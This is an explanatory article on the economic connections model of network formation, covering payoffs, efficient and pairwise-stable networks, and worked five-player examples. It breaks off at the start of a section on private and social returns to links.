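# The connections model of network formation, and why individually chosen networks can have too few links

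## The connections model: who pays for a link and who benefits

The connections model is a mathematical model of how networks form when people choose their own contacts. Jackson and Wolinsky (1996) introduced it in *A Strategic Model of Social and Economic Networks* as one of two examples within a more general theory. Each person pays for their own contacts. They benefit from those contacts, less from their contacts' contacts, and less again with each further step. Economists use the model to compare the network that would be best for a group with the networks its members would build themselves, which may differ.

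Keeping up a contact takes time and effort, and part of the benefit is what the contact has heard from other people. Job hunting is the usual example. Jackson (2010), in *An Overview of Social Networks and Economic Applications*, cites a 1951 study in which Myers and Shultz interviewed textile workers in a New England mill town. They found that 62 percent had learned of their first job through a social contact, while 23 percent had applied directly. The sociologist Mark Granovetter later interviewed people in Massachusetts, 54 of whom had found their latest job through a contact. More than a quarter of the 54 had heard of the job from somebody they met less than once a year. Granovetter argued that such acquaintances often move in different circles, and so hear news that close friends do not.

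Jackson, Rogers and Zenou (2016), in *Networks*, give the example of a person who lets an old friendship lapse. The old friend might have passed on news of a job opening, which might have been very useful to the person's current friends. But those friends had no say in whether the friendship continued, and they did none of the work of keeping it up.

Friendship is the main example, but links can also represent other relationships. Goyal (2015), in *Networks in Economics*, lists co-authorship, collaboration between firms, trading links between buyers and sellers, and free-trade agreements between countries, all of which require the approval of both sides. The costs depend on the relationship. For friendship, *New Models and Methods for Formation and Analysis of Social Networks* (2017) mentions doing favours, giving information and spending time. The connections model best suits relationships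 in which the other person's contacts are an asset. Co-authorship fits less well, because a co-author's other projects leave less time for each existing one, and Jackson and Wolinsky wrote a separate model for that case.

### Networks, paths and distances

The people, firms or countries in a network are its players, or nodes, and n is the number of players. A link is a direct two-way relationship between two players, and links do not vary in strength. A network is a list of the pairs that are linked. Five players, A, B, C, D and E, make up ten pairs, and each pair is either linked or not, so there are 2 to the power of 10, or 1,024, possible networks among them.

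Suppose a network has five players and three links: A with B, B with C, and D with E. A can reach C by a path, or chain of links, through B. The distance between two players is the number of links on the shortest path between them, so A is at distance 1 from B and distance 2 from C. No path leads from A to D, so the distance between them is infinite. A component is a group of players who can all reach one another and have no links to anyone outside the group. This network has two components, one containing A, B and C and the other containing D and E.

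Four network shapes come up repeatedly. In the empty network, nobody has any links. In the complete network, every pair of players is linked, which takes ten links for five players. In a star, one player, the centre, is linked to each of the others, called leaves, and there are no other links. If A is the centre of a five-player star, the four links are AB, AC, AD and AE. In a ring, the players form a single closed loop, such as the five links AB, BC, CD, DE and EA. In both of these five-player networks, nobody is more than two steps from anybody else. Distances grow in larger rings (in a ring of six, players on opposite sides are three steps apart), but the leaves of a star stay two steps apart however many there are.

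### The payoff formula

Jackson and Wolinsky write the payoff of player i in a network g as

uᵢ(g) = wᵢᵢ + Σ δ^(tᵢⱼ) · wᵢⱼ − Σ cᵢⱼ

The first sum runs over every other player j, and the second only over those with whom i has a link. The symbols have the following meanings:

- wᵢⱼ is the intrinsic value of player j to player i, which is zero or more, and wᵢᵢ is what i has without anybody else's help.
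- tᵢⱼ is the distance between i and j.
- δ, the decay factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Raising it to the power of the distance makes remote players worth less than near ones.
- cᵢⱼ is what i pays to maintain the link with j.

The lower δ is, the faster value decays with distance. With δ = 0.9, a player at distance 1, 2 or 3 delivers 90, 81 or about 73 percent of their intrinsic value; with δ = 0.5, the figures are 50, 25 and 12.5 percent. A player whom i cannot reach is at infinite distance and contributes nothing. Two players may value each other differently and have different costs for the link between them. If a novice values an expert at 3, the expert values the novice at 1, and δ = 0.5, their link brings the novice 1.5 and the expert 0.5 before subtracting its costs.

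Most of the results concern the symmetric version, in which all players are alike. Every other player has an intrinsic value of 1, a player's value to themselves is 0 (the printed article has these two the wrong way round), and each end of every link pays the same cost c. If dᵢ is the number of links that player i has, the formula shrinks to

uᵢ(g) = Σ δ^(tᵢⱼ) − c · dᵢ

A player's payoff is the sum of δ raised to the power of the distance to each other player, minus c for each of the player's own links. Jackson (2003), in *A Survey of Models of Network Formation*, works through the case of three players in a line. The middle player pays for two links and has two direct contacts, for a payoff of 2δ − 2c. Each end player pays for one link but reaches two people, for a payoff of δ + δ² − c. The difference widens in the four-player star that *New Models and Methods for Formation and Analysis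 of Social Networks* uses as its illustration, where the centre receives 3δ − 3c and each leaf receives δ + 2δ² − c. The centre is linked directly to everyone, so it has no indirect contacts. Each new leaf gives every existing leaf another δ² at no cost to them.

The total value of a network is the sum of all the players' payoffs. Jackson and Wolinsky use this sum to measure the group's welfare, regardless of how evenly the payoffs are distributed.

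### What the model assumes

A link forms only if both players agree to it, but either can cut it alone. Each pays c, so a link costs society 2c. *Optimal Network Design under Node Failures* (2026), which studies networks whose members may fail, still has both players pay for a link and lets it form only if both gain.

Players in the model cannot pay each other, so a leaf who gains a great deal from the centre's other links cannot offer the centre anything to maintain them. Jackson and Wolinsky suggest that this fits social networks best, where by convention people do not pay each other for friendship. They also analyse a version with payments, which may well be more natural for firms or countries.

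Only the shortest path between two players counts. In the ring of five, A can reach C through B or through E and D, but the longer route adds nothing to A's payoff. This is reasonable if links never fail. If news gets across each link only with some probability, a spare route is also valuable, as Jackson and Wolinsky acknowledge. The symmetric formula also ignores crowding, so a centre with a hundred leaves is as useful to each of them as a centre with four. A player's tenth contact is worth as much as the first at the same distance, though Jackson and Wolinsky name diminishing value as an obvious extension.

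Jackson and Wolinsky say their results adapt easily if the decay term δ^t is replaced with another function that never rises with distance. In one such variant, benefits stop after two steps, so people gain from friends and friends of friends but from nobody further away.

Jackson and colleagues point out that the model takes the value of friends of friends as given and does not derive it from any process of learning or diffusion. Someone applying the model to job news, for example, has to argue separately that the news loses value at each step roughly as the model assumes.

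### Where the model came from

Jackson and Wolinsky drew on work about communication in cooperative game theory, which studies what groups can earn by acting together and how they might divide it. In 1977 Roger Myerson added a network to cooperative games, so that a group could produce something only if links connected its members. In a game published in 1988, Robert Aumann and Myerson let the players build the network themselves, with pairs deciding one after another whether to form a link. Jackson, in *Network Formation*, calls this game an important precursor but says it is hard to analyse even with three players.

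In Myerson's games, value depends on who can reach whom but not on the route, so three players can produce the same total value whether they are linked in a line or a triangle. Jackson and Wolinsky made value depend on the network itself, so the two can differ. The triangle brings the line's two end players closer together but adds the cost of another link. This makes it possible to ask whether people who can already reach one another have too few or too many links.

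Sanjeev Goyal had meanwhile developed a related model, in which one player can form a link alone, in the 1993 discussion paper "Sustainable Communication Networks". Jackson and Wolinsky describe it as close to theirs in flavour and motivation. Bala and Goyal (1996) built on that paper in *Self-Organization in Communication Networks*. In their version, players pay for the links they form and receive a fixed value for each person whose information they can reach, with no decay. Information flows only towards the player who formed the link. Bala and Goyal (2000), in *A Noncooperative Model of Network Formation*, then let the value of indirect links depend on decay, still with the whole cost on the player who initiates the link. Goyal's examples of one-sided links are citations, links between web pages and following somebody on Twitter. The difference matters for welfare because a player who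 needs nobody's consent can create a link that the other side would never have paid for.

### Five players, with numbers

Suppose there are five players, with δ = 0.5 and c = 0.6. A link gives each of its two players a benefit of 0.5 and costs each of them 0.6, so two players linked only to each other would each lose 0.1. A link is therefore worthwhile to a player only if it also brings indirect contacts, and a contact at distance 2 is worth 0.25.

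| Network and position | Benefits | Link costs | Payoff | Total for the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star, centre | 4 × 0.5 = 2.0 | 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 | −0.4 | 2.2 |
| Star, each of four leaves | 0.5 + 3 × 0.25 = 1.25 | 0.6 | 0.65 | (as above) |
| Ring, each of five players | 2 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.25 = 1.5 | 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Empty network, each player | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every player in the ring gets the same payoff, which is higher than it would be with no links. The star has a higher total payoff, 2.2 against 1.5, because it has one link fewer. In both networks every pair is within two steps, so the ring's extra link only brings one more pair from distance 2 to distance 1. That raises the two players' combined benefits by 2 × (0.5 − 0.25) = 0.5 and costs them 1.2, and the net loss of 0.7 is the difference between the totals.

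The star's payoffs are very uneven, however. Its four links bring direct benefits of 4.0 but cost 4.8, so the surplus comes entirely from the leaves' access to one another, which is worth 0.75 to each leaf and 3.0 in total. The centre provides that access but gets none of the 3.0. It also pays half the cost of every link, so it ends up 0.4 worse off than it would be with no links.

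## Which network is best for the group

In the five-player example, the star has a higher total payoff than the ring, but its centre would be better off with no links at all. Whether the star is the better network depends on how one weighs the leaves' gains against the centre's loss. Jackson and Wolinsky compare networks by total payoff. They call a network strongly efficient if no other network of the same players has a higher total. Later authors usually say "efficient". Any group has a finite number of possible networks, so at least one must be efficient.

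### Three standards of efficiency

Economists also use a weaker standard, Pareto efficiency. One network Pareto-dominates another if it leaves nobody worse off and makes somebody better off. A network is Pareto efficient if no other network dominates it.

With δ = 0.5 and c = 0.6, the ring of five gives every player a payoff of 0.3, so it dominates the empty network, where everyone gets zero. The star has a higher total payoff than the empty network but does not dominate it, because the centre's payoff is −0.4. The ring is Pareto efficient, as every alternative makes somebody worse off. For example, cutting one link to turn it into a line raises the payoffs of the two end players to about 0.34 but lowers their neighbours' payoffs to 0.175. The star is Pareto efficient too, because any network that dominated it would have a higher total payoff, and none does. Pareto efficiency therefore does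 not rank the ring against the star.

The two standards make different assumptions about moving benefits between players. Pareto efficiency takes each player's payoff in each network as fixed. Comparing totals makes most sense if benefits can move freely between players. Jackson (2001) shows in *The Stability and Efficiency of Economic and Social Networks* that a network is efficient if and only if it is Pareto efficient under every way of dividing the totals.

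Jackson also proposes an intermediate standard, constrained efficiency, which allows benefits to be transferred between players under two conditions. Component balance requires that whatever a component produces goes to its own members. Anonymity requires that a player's share depends on their position in the network and not on who they are. A network is constrained efficient if it is Pareto efficient under every division that meets both conditions. A component whose members had to support outsiders could break away, and Jackson notes that a government that wanted to avoid this would respect component balance.

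Jackson uses small examples, with values that do not come from the connections model, to show that the three standards differ. In one, a complete network of five players is worth 10, a linked pair is worth 2, a fully linked trio is worth 9, and any other component is worth nothing. The efficient network is a pair and a separate trio, with a total value of 11. But component balance limits the pair to the 2 it produces, so under anonymity each member gets only 1, compared with 2 in the complete network. The complete network is therefore constrained efficient but not efficient.

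In another example, three players in a line produce a total of 8. The middle player gets 4 and the others get 2 each. The complete network produces 9, or 3 each. The line is Pareto efficient, because the middle player would lose by moving to the complete network. It is not constrained efficient, because all three would prefer the complete network if they split the 8 equally.

### The efficiency theorem

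Jackson and Wolinsky proved that only three kinds of network can be uniquely efficient in the symmetric connections model:

- the complete network, if c < δ − δ²
- a star that includes everybody, if δ − δ² < c < δ + ((n − 2)/2)δ²
- the empty network, if c > δ + ((n − 2)/2)δ²

Any player could be the centre of the star, so only its shape is unique. For five players with δ = 0.5, the two thresholds are 0.25 and 0.875. The totals at three link costs are as follows.

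| Link cost c | Complete network | Ring | Star | Empty network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.0 | 6.5 | 6.2 | 0 |
| 0.6 | −2.0 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 0 |
| 1.0 | −10.0 | −2.5 | −1.0 | 0 |

Shahrivar and Sundaram note in *The Strategic Formation of Multi-Layer Networks* (2015) that more than one network is best at each threshold. At the upper threshold, the star and the empty network both have a total of zero. At the lower one, the star has the same total as the complete network and every other network in which no two players are more than two steps apart. With c = 0.25, for example, the star, the ring and the complete network of five players all have a total of 5.

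Jackson and Wolinsky see some of the same logic in research on airlines, which often route passengers through a hub. But as Jackson notes in a survey of the field, an airline can plan all its routes itself, while a social network depends on the decisions of many people.

### Proof of the theorem

Suppose c is below δ − δ² and two players are not linked. They are at least two steps apart, so each gets at most δ² from the other. With a link, each would get δ at a cost of c, and δ − c is more than δ². Nobody else can lose, because a new link never lengthens a shortest path and only the two players it connects bear its cost. Adding any missing link therefore raises the total, so the complete network is the only efficient one.

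Now suppose that c is above δ − δ², and take a component with m players and k links. Connecting m players takes at least m − 1 links. Each link is worth 2δ − 2c to its two ends together. The component has m(m − 1)/2 pairs of players, of which k are linked. The remaining pairs are at least two steps apart, so each is worth at most 2δ², or δ² to each player. The value of the component is therefore at most

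k(2δ − 2c) + (m(m − 1) − 2k)δ²

An extra link adds 2δ − 2c in direct value but turns one indirect pair into a direct one, which removes 2δ². The net change is 2(δ − c − δ²), which is negative at this level of cost. The maximum is therefore highest when the component has as few links as possible, m − 1, and it is then

(m − 1)(2δ − 2c) + (m − 1)(m − 2)δ²

A star reaches this figure because it has m − 1 links and all its leaves are two steps apart. Any other connected network with m − 1 links has a lower total value, because at least one pair is three or more steps apart and that pair is worth less than 2δ².

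In the five-player example with c = 0.6, each link has a net direct value of −0.2 and each indirect pair is worth at most 0.5. The group's total value is therefore at most 2.2 with four links, 1.5 with five and 0.8 with six. The star reaches 2.2 because it has four links and all six of its indirect pairs are two steps apart. A line also has four links, but its total is 1.325 because three of its indirect pairs are three or four steps apart.

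So every component of an efficient network is a star, but there could still be several stars, or some players with no links. No star in an efficient network can have a negative value, since deleting its links would raise the total. Suppose there are two stars, with a and b players. Combining them into one star takes one more link than they had between them, and the surplus per link becomes

2δ − 2c + (a + b − 2)δ²

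In the separate stars, the last term was only (a − 2)δ² or (b − 2)δ². The combined star has more links and a larger surplus on each, so its total is higher. For example, with δ = 0.5 and c = 0.6, two stars of three players are worth 0.1 each, while a star of six is worth 4.0. Connecting a player who has no links to a star raises the total for the same reason.

That leaves only a star with all n players or no links at all. The star has a positive total if 2δ − 2c + (n − 2)δ² is positive, so the upper threshold for c is δ + (n − 2)δ²/2.

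### A shorter argument from benefit per link

*Optimal Network Design under Node Failures* includes a quicker way to find the upper threshold, which is to set costs aside at first and calculate how much benefit a network can produce per link. The paper covers players who may fail, but the argument is simplest when every player is certain to survive.

Take a component with b players and k links, and count each pair twice, because both players benefit. There are b(b − 1) such benefits, of which 2k are direct. Since k is at least b − 1, the number of indirect benefits is at most bk − 2k, or k(b − 2). That is at most n − 2 per link, each worth no more than δ². Adding the 2δ in direct benefits, no network can produce more than

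2δ + (n − 2)δ²

per link. Only a star that includes everybody reaches this limit.

For five players with δ = 0.5, the star produces a total benefit of 1.75 per link, compared with about 1.53 for the line, 1.5 for the ring and 1.0 for the complete network. Each link costs the group 2c, so no network of five players with any links can break even if c is above 0.875, half of the star's benefit per link.

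Below that cost, the star has the largest surplus per link. A network with fewer than n − 1 links therefore has a smaller total surplus, because it has both fewer links and a smaller surplus per link. This covers every collection of smaller stars, so there is no need to combine them one by one. The argument does not show that the star is better than networks with more links, which could have a larger total surplus despite a smaller surplus per link. Showing that still requires comparing c with δ − δ², as in the original proof.

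### How the thresholds depend on group size

With δ = 0.5, the star is efficient for link costs between 0.25 and 0.875 in a group of five, and between 0.25 and 12.75 in a group of 100. The lower threshold, δ − δ², is what each of two people who already share a contact would gain from a direct link, so it does not depend on the size of the group. It is highest when δ = 0.5. If δ is higher, a contact's contact is almost as good as a direct contact, and if δ is lower, even a direct contact is worth little.

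The upper threshold rises because the number of pairs of leaves grows much faster than the number of links. A star of five has four links and six pairs of leaves, or 1.5 pairs per link. A star of 100 has 99 links and 4,851 pairs of leaves, or 49 per link. Each pair is worth 0.5, so a link in the larger star produces 24.5 in indirect benefits and 1 in direct benefits. The threshold is half of that total, or 12.75. Every extra player raises it by δ²/2, which is 0.125 here.

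The figure of 12.75 is not a reliable estimate for a real group of 100 people, because the model ignores crowding. If a centre with 99 contacts became overloaded, the upper threshold would rise more slowly with group size or stop rising.

### Other patterns of benefit

The theorem holds for any positive benefit b(t) that falls with distance t, not only when value falls by the same proportion at each step. Jackson (2008) proves this in *Social and Economic Networks*, using a generalisation by Bloch and Jackson. The thresholds become b(1) − b(2) and b(1) + ((n − 2)/2)b(2). Benefits at three or more steps do not appear, because no two people in a complete network or a star are more than two steps apart.

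The star is efficient over a wider range of link costs when a contact's contact is worth more. Suppose a direct contact is worth 0.5 in a group of five. If a contact's contact is worth 0.45, the star is efficient for costs between 0.05 and 1.175. If a contact's contact is worth only 0.05, the range shrinks to between 0.45 and 0.575.

Shahrivar and Sundaram note that the same three networks remain optimal if benefits do not fall with distance over some range, but other networks may tie with them. For example, if players three steps apart are worth as much to each other as players two steps apart, a line of four players is as good as a star of four. They also consider a planner who needs to connect only certain pairs. The best network may then be neither a star nor complete, and finding it is NP-hard, so no known method solves all large cases quickly.

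The star's being best also depends on the assumption that only the shortest path between two players counts. *Strategic Centrality and the Emergence of Core-Periphery Networks* (2026) studies a model in which welfare depends on all the walks in a network, which are routes along its links that may visit the same player more than once. In that model, the best network is always either empty or complete. Linking two leaves of a star creates many new walks, whereas in the connections model it only shortens the distance between those two players from two steps to one.

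### When the total is the right standard

The centre of a star has a payoff of (n − 1)(δ − c), which is negative whenever c is above δ. With δ = 0.5, the star is efficient but its centre has a negative payoff for costs between 0.5 and 0.875 in a group of five, and between 0.5 and 12.75 in a group of 100. In the larger group, that is almost the whole range in which the star is efficient. Wherever the star is uniquely efficient, the centre's payoff is lower than a leaf's by (n − 2)(c − δ + δ²), even when the centre's payoff is positive.

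Jackson considers the total payoff the more natural standard when payoffs can be redistributed, for instance through taxes and subsidies. The total can also make sense when payoffs are fixed, if one is willing to add up different people's gains and losses, as utilitarians do. Otherwise Pareto efficiency may be more reasonable, although it often leaves many networks unranked.

This choice matters a lot in a group of 100 with δ = 0.5 and c = 12. In a star, each leaf gets 13 and the centre gets −1,138.5, for a total of 148.5. If each leaf paid the centre 11.5, the centre would break even and each leaf would still have 1.5. If such payments are possible, there is a good case for calling the star the best network, though the players might not agree to them. Without payments, the star requires one person to bear a huge loss for everyone else's benefit.

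In the symmetric model, the constrained efficient networks are the ones with the highest total payoff. Suppose the members of each component, who are all connected directly or indirectly, share its value equally, which satisfies both of Jackson's conditions. Each player then gets 0.44 in the star of five, compared with 0.3 in the ring. In general, no component of any network has a higher average payoff than the efficient network, so sharing within components is enough to make everyone at least as well off in the efficient network as in any other.

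The average also matters when players can't share their payoffs, if each has an equal chance of being the centre. Each player in the star of five would then have an expected payoff of 0.44, and would prefer the star to the ring unless strongly averse to risk. This argument is weaker if everyone knows in advance who will be in the middle. A planner who cared most about the worst-off player would choose the ring, in which nobody gets less than 0.3.

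Both planners would reject the empty network in the five-player case, since every player does better in the ring. In the group of 100 with c = 12, the choice of standard matters more. Any player with three or more links loses, because three links cost 36 and would bring at most 25.5, even if everybody else were within two steps. If nobody has more than two links, the network consists of lines and rings, in which each player's benefits are below 2 and a single link costs 12. Any network with links therefore leaves somebody worse off than the empty network, so the empty network is Pareto efficient. The only reason to say that this group would have too few links is that the star has a higher total.

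## Which networks survive individual choice

A planner who wanted a star could order people to form one. Without a planner, a network lasts only if nobody gains by cutting one of their links and no unlinked pair would both agree to add one. Jackson and Wolinsky call a network that meets both conditions pairwise stable.

More exactly, let g − ij be the network g without the link between i and j, and let g + ij be g with that link added. Then g is pairwise stable if

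- for every link ij in g, uᵢ(g) ≥ uᵢ(g − ij) and uⱼ(g) ≥ uⱼ(g − ij)
- for every unlinked pair i and j, if uᵢ(g + ij) > uᵢ(g), then uⱼ(g + ij) < uⱼ(g)

An existing link lasts only if neither of the players it connects would be better off without it, because either can cut it alone. A missing link stays missing if adding it would make at least one of the two players worse off. If one would gain and the other would neither gain nor lose, the link forms. Jackson and Wolinsky also considered a version in which both have to gain, and most of their discussion holds for either version.

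In the connections model, a player deciding whether to keep a link compares its cost with the benefits they would lose without it. In the star of five with δ = 0.5 and c = 0.6, each link costs the centre 0.6 and brings it a benefit of 0.5. The centre therefore gains 0.1 by cutting a link, so the star is not stable even though it is efficient. The leaf would lose benefits of 1.25 but cannot stop the centre from cutting the link.

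### Why Nash equilibrium is too permissive

Game theorists would normally look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing their own choice while everyone else keeps theirs. Roger Myerson described a simple game of link formation in 1991. The players simultaneously list the people they want links with, and a link forms between any two who list each other.

If nobody names anybody, a player who names someone creates no link, because that person has not named them back. The empty network is therefore always an equilibrium, however valuable the links would be. *Building social networks under consent* (2019), a survey of this research, concludes that the game makes network formation look difficult or even impossible, but still calls it the most natural model of mutual consent.

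Many other networks are equilibria too. With five players, δ = 0.5 and c = 0.1, all 1,024 possible networks are. A player who cut a link would lose at least 0.25 in benefits and save only 0.1. Every missing link would benefit both players it connected, but neither can add it alone. Buechel and Hellmann (2012), in *Under-connected and over-connected networks*, list this kind of miscoordination as a source of inefficiency separate from externalities. Pairwise stability removes it by letting two players agree to add a link, so only the complete network is pairwise stable.

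Adding a link requires both people to agree, but either can cut it alone, which favours sparse networks even when the payoffs do not. *The Expected Number of Pairwise Stable Networks* (2026) gives a formula for the probability that a network is stable when payoffs are random. The empty network has the highest probability and the complete network the lowest. In the simplest case, there are two players, each equally likely to prefer being linked or unlinked. The link is stable only if both prefer it, which has a probability of 1/4, so the empty network is stable with a probability of 3/4.

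### What pairwise stability leaves out

The test considers one link at a time, but Calvó-Armengol and İlkılıç (2008), in *Pairwise-stability and Nash equilibria in network formation*, showed that in the connections model nobody in a network that passes it can gain by cutting several links at once. Suppose player A has links with B and C. Cutting only the link with B moves A further from the people whom A reaches fastest only through B. Cutting only the link with C does the same for a different set of people. If A cuts both, everyone in either set ends up at least as far away as after the single cut, and others may move further away too. A therefore loses at least the sum of the two separate losses, but saves exactly 2c. If A can't gain by cutting either link alone, A can't gain by cutting both. In the ring of five with δ = 0.5, for example, a player loses benefits of 0.5625 by cutting one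 link and 1.5 by cutting both, which is more than twice as much.

Other omissions can matter: a player cannot swap one contact for another in a single move, three or more people cannot reorganise their links together, and players do not consider how others will respond. Jackson thinks this lack of foresight is reasonable in large networks, where a firm connecting its computers to the internet would hardly consider how the internet will develop as a result. It is less reasonable for a few airlines negotiating alliances.

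Jackson suggests treating pairwise stability as a necessary but not sufficient condition for a network to last. Jackson and Wolinsky chose it partly because it is weak. If the efficient network fails this test, it will also fail a stricter one that adds swaps or group moves. But it could still last if players have foresight, because a player who expects a bad reaction might keep a link that the test assumes they would cut.

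Some models have no pairwise stable network. Jackson describes one, from work with Alison Watts, in which people trade two goods with everyone they can reach. In units of 1/96, a person's expected gain from trade is 12 with one trading partner, 16 with two and 18 with three, and each link costs each of its two players 5. Suppose there are two separate pairs, 1–2 and 3–4. Players 2 and 3 link up, because each gains 6 for a cost of 5. Player 3 then drops player 4, who now adds only 2 to player 3's gain. Player 2 then drops player 3, who adds only 4 to player 2's gain. Players 3 and 4 are now alone, so they link up again, and the cycle can start over. The symmetric connections model does not have this problem, because at every link cost at least one of the complete network, the star and the empty network is stable.

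### The stability theorem

Jackson and Wolinsky proved four results about pairwise stable networks in the symmetric model:

- At most one component has any links.
- If c < δ − δ², only the complete network is stable.
- If δ − δ² < c < δ, a star that includes everybody is stable, but other networks may be too.
- If c > δ, every player in a stable network has either no links or at least two.

To prove that only one component has links, suppose that A and B are linked in one component and C and D in another. A is willing to keep the link with B, so what A gets through B is worth at least c. If C linked to B, C would get all of those benefits plus δ² from reaching A, so C would gain. By the same argument, B would gain too, because C's other contacts are worth at least as much to B as they are to D, and B would also get δ² from reaching D. Since B and C would both agree to a link, the network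 is not stable.

At low costs, as the efficiency proof showed, both members of any unlinked pair would gain from a link. Once the network is complete, nobody cuts a link, because that would replace δ − c with δ², which is less at these costs.

When c is between δ − δ² and δ, the star is stable. The centre gains δ − c, which is positive, from each link, and a leaf gains even more from its only link, which connects it to everybody else. Two leaves who linked to each other would each gain only δ − δ² in benefits, which is less than c. With three players, the star is the only stable network in this range, but with four players another network is always stable too. If c is below δ − δ³, the ring of four is also stable, because cutting a link would move a neighbour from one step away to three. If c is above δ − δ³, the line of four is stable instead, because its two ends are three steps apart and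 would not gain by closing the loop.

Finally, suppose that c is above δ and a player has only one link. The player at the other end gets δ from the link, reaches nobody else through it, and pays c, so that player cuts it. This rules out every network in which some player has only one link, including all stars and lines. The empty network is stable, because a first link would give each of the two players δ − c, which is negative.

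Only the star and the empty network can be efficient at these costs, so any stable network that has links is inefficient. When the star is efficient, the empty network is inefficient too, so no efficient network is stable.

At still higher costs the conflict disappears. Buechel and Hellmann point out that if the empty network is the only efficient one, no other network is stable. Every network with links then has a negative total payoff, so at least one player has a negative payoff. That player would gain by cutting all their links and therefore, by the result of Calvó-Armengol and İlkılıç, would also gain by cutting some single link.

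### A map for five players

The theorem does not list every stable network, but researchers can do so for small groups. Norman Hummon's simulations in 2000 ended in some networks that were missing from the formal analysis. In 2006 Patrick Doreian worked out the cost ranges for groups of three, four and five. *Cost range and the stable network structures* (Xie and Cui, 2008) corrected his results for five players. For costs above δ, for instance, Doreian had listed only the empty network and missed the ring. The corrected results for δ = 0.5 are as follows.

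| Link cost c | Stable networks | Efficient network |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | Complete | Complete |
| 0.25 to 0.375 | Star, ring, two-hub network | Star |
| 0.375 to 0.5 | Star, ring, star with a tail | Star |
| 0.5 to 0.5625 | Ring, empty | Star |
| 0.5625 to 0.875 | Empty | Star |
| Above 0.875 | Empty | Empty |

In the two-hub network, two players are each linked to all three of the others, and there are no other links. The star with a tail is a star of four with the fifth player attached to a leaf. The change at 0.375 has the same cause in both networks, because 0.375 is the benefit of bringing a player from three steps away to one. Above that cost, the hubs in the two-hub network start cutting links. Below it, the player at the end of the tail in the other network would agree to link with a leaf on the other side.

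For costs between 0.25 and 0.5, people could therefore keep the efficient network but might end up in another one. The totals differ fairly little. At c = 0.4, they are 3.8 for the star, 3.5 for the ring and 3.3 for the star with a tail.

The star fails as soon as c rises above 0.5. The ring lasts a little longer. A player who cuts one of its links ends up at the end of a line, so the neighbour at the other end of the link moves from one step away to four, and the person beyond that neighbour moves from two steps to three. The loss is

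δ + δ² − δ³ − δ⁴ = 0.5 + 0.25 − 0.125 − 0.0625 = 0.5625

Nobody cuts a link while c is below this figure. Nobody adds a link across the ring either, because it would bring only one person closer, from two steps to one, for a benefit of 0.25.

The empty network is also stable in this range, so the outcome may depend on where the group starts. At c = 0.55, everyone in the ring has a payoff of 0.4. But if there are no links yet, the first two people to form one would each lose 0.05. All five would have to agree to form the ring together, and pairwise stability does not allow for that.

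### Why no other network survives above 0.5

Suppose that c is above 0.5 and that a stable network has links but is not the ring of five. Everyone in it who has links has at least two, so it must contain a closed loop. If that loop includes all five people, the network must also have a link across it, which creates a triangle. The network therefore contains a triangle or a loop of four.

A player who cuts a link in a triangle loses 0.25, because the player at the other end is then two steps away instead of one. The two players outside the triangle move at most one step further away, so the player who cuts the link loses at most another 0.125 for each of them. The link is therefore worth at most 0.5 to that player.

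In a loop of four, cutting a link moves the player at its other end from one step away to at most three, a loss of up to 0.375. The other two members of the loop are no further away. The fifth player either has no links or has at least two links to the loop, and so moves at most from two steps away to three, a loss of up to 0.125. The total loss is again at most 0.5.

The requirement that everyone has two links matters here. If the fifth player were attached to the loop by a single link, a link in the loop could be worth 0.5625 to one of the two players it connects. But that network would not be stable, because at this link cost somebody would cut the fifth player off.

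So in every network except the ring and the empty network, at least one person gains by cutting a link. Once c passes 0.5625, people in the ring also gain by cutting a link. Between 0.5625 and 0.875, only the empty network is stable, even though the star's total payoff is still positive and falls from 2.5 to zero as c rises.

### The ring as a prisoner's dilemma

The empty network has a lower total payoff than the star, and it can also be worse for every player than the ring. Each of the five players in the ring gets 1.5 − 2c, which is positive when c is below 0.75. When c is between 0.5625 and 0.75, all five would therefore be better off in the ring than with no links, but each would gain by dropping a link.

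At c = 0.6, for example, A saves 0.6 by cutting the link with E and loses only 0.5625 in benefits. The network is then a line, which has loose ends, so further cuts follow.

| Network | A | B | C | D | E | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Line A–B–C–D–E | 0.3375 | 0.175 | 0.3 | 0.175 | 0.3375 | 1.325 |
| Line B–C–D–E | 0 | 0.275 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.275 | 0.65 |
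| Line C–D–E | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | −0.2 | 0.15 | 0.1 |
| Pair D–E | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Empty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Jackson calls a sequence like this an improving path, because each change benefits whoever makes it. B gains 0.1 by dropping A, C gains 0.1 by dropping B, and so on until there are no links left. A made the first cut to gain 0.0375 but ends up 0.3 worse off than at the start. A player who foresaw this might have kept the link.

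This resembles a many-person prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, but all of them do worse if nobody cooperates. Here, though, whether a player gains by cutting a link depends on the network. Once the ring has become a line of five, C would lose 0.15 by cutting either link.

The first cut is attractive because A can still reach everybody the long way round. D and E are now three and four steps away, but together they are still worth δ³ + δ⁴, or 0.1875, to A. This equals the gap between the link cost at which the ring stops being stable, 0.5625, and the link cost at which it stops being worthwhile, 0.75.

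The dilemma therefore depends on what distant contacts are worth. In the variant where people benefit only from friends and friends of friends, A would get nothing from D and E after the cut, and the ring of five would be stable for c up to 0.75. Jackson and Wolinsky proved that in this variant, no two members of a stable component are more than three steps apart, and if c is above δ, no member can separate two others by cutting links. In the standard model, stable networks with links can also take more complicated forms, such as a 16-player network that Jackson and Wolinsky constructed.

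A similar failure can occur with four players. Jackson shows that if c is between δ and δ + δ²/2, the empty network is the only stable one, but everybody would be better off in a line. With δ = 0.5 and c = 0.6, the two end players in the line each have a payoff of 0.275 and the two middle players each have 0.05. The line is not stable because each middle player would gain 0.1 by dropping the link to the end player next to them. A ring of four is not stable either, since each link adds only 0.375 to the benefits of each player it connects, which is less than c.

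With five players and c between 0.75 and 0.875, the empty network is Pareto efficient, as it is in the group of 100 with c = 12. Any player with two or more links has costs that exceed the benefits, and if nobody has more than one link, the network consists of separate pairs, whose members also lose. The star improves on the empty network only in total payoff. At c = 0.8, each of the four leaves gains 0.45, while the centre loses 1.2.

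## Why private and social returns differ, and how cost, decay and group size set the gap

A group can lose a valuable link because one of the two people who pay for it gets too little out of it. If v(g) is the total payoff of network g, the value to the group of a link between i and j is

v(g + ij) − v(g) = (i's gain) + (j's gain) + (everybody else's gains)

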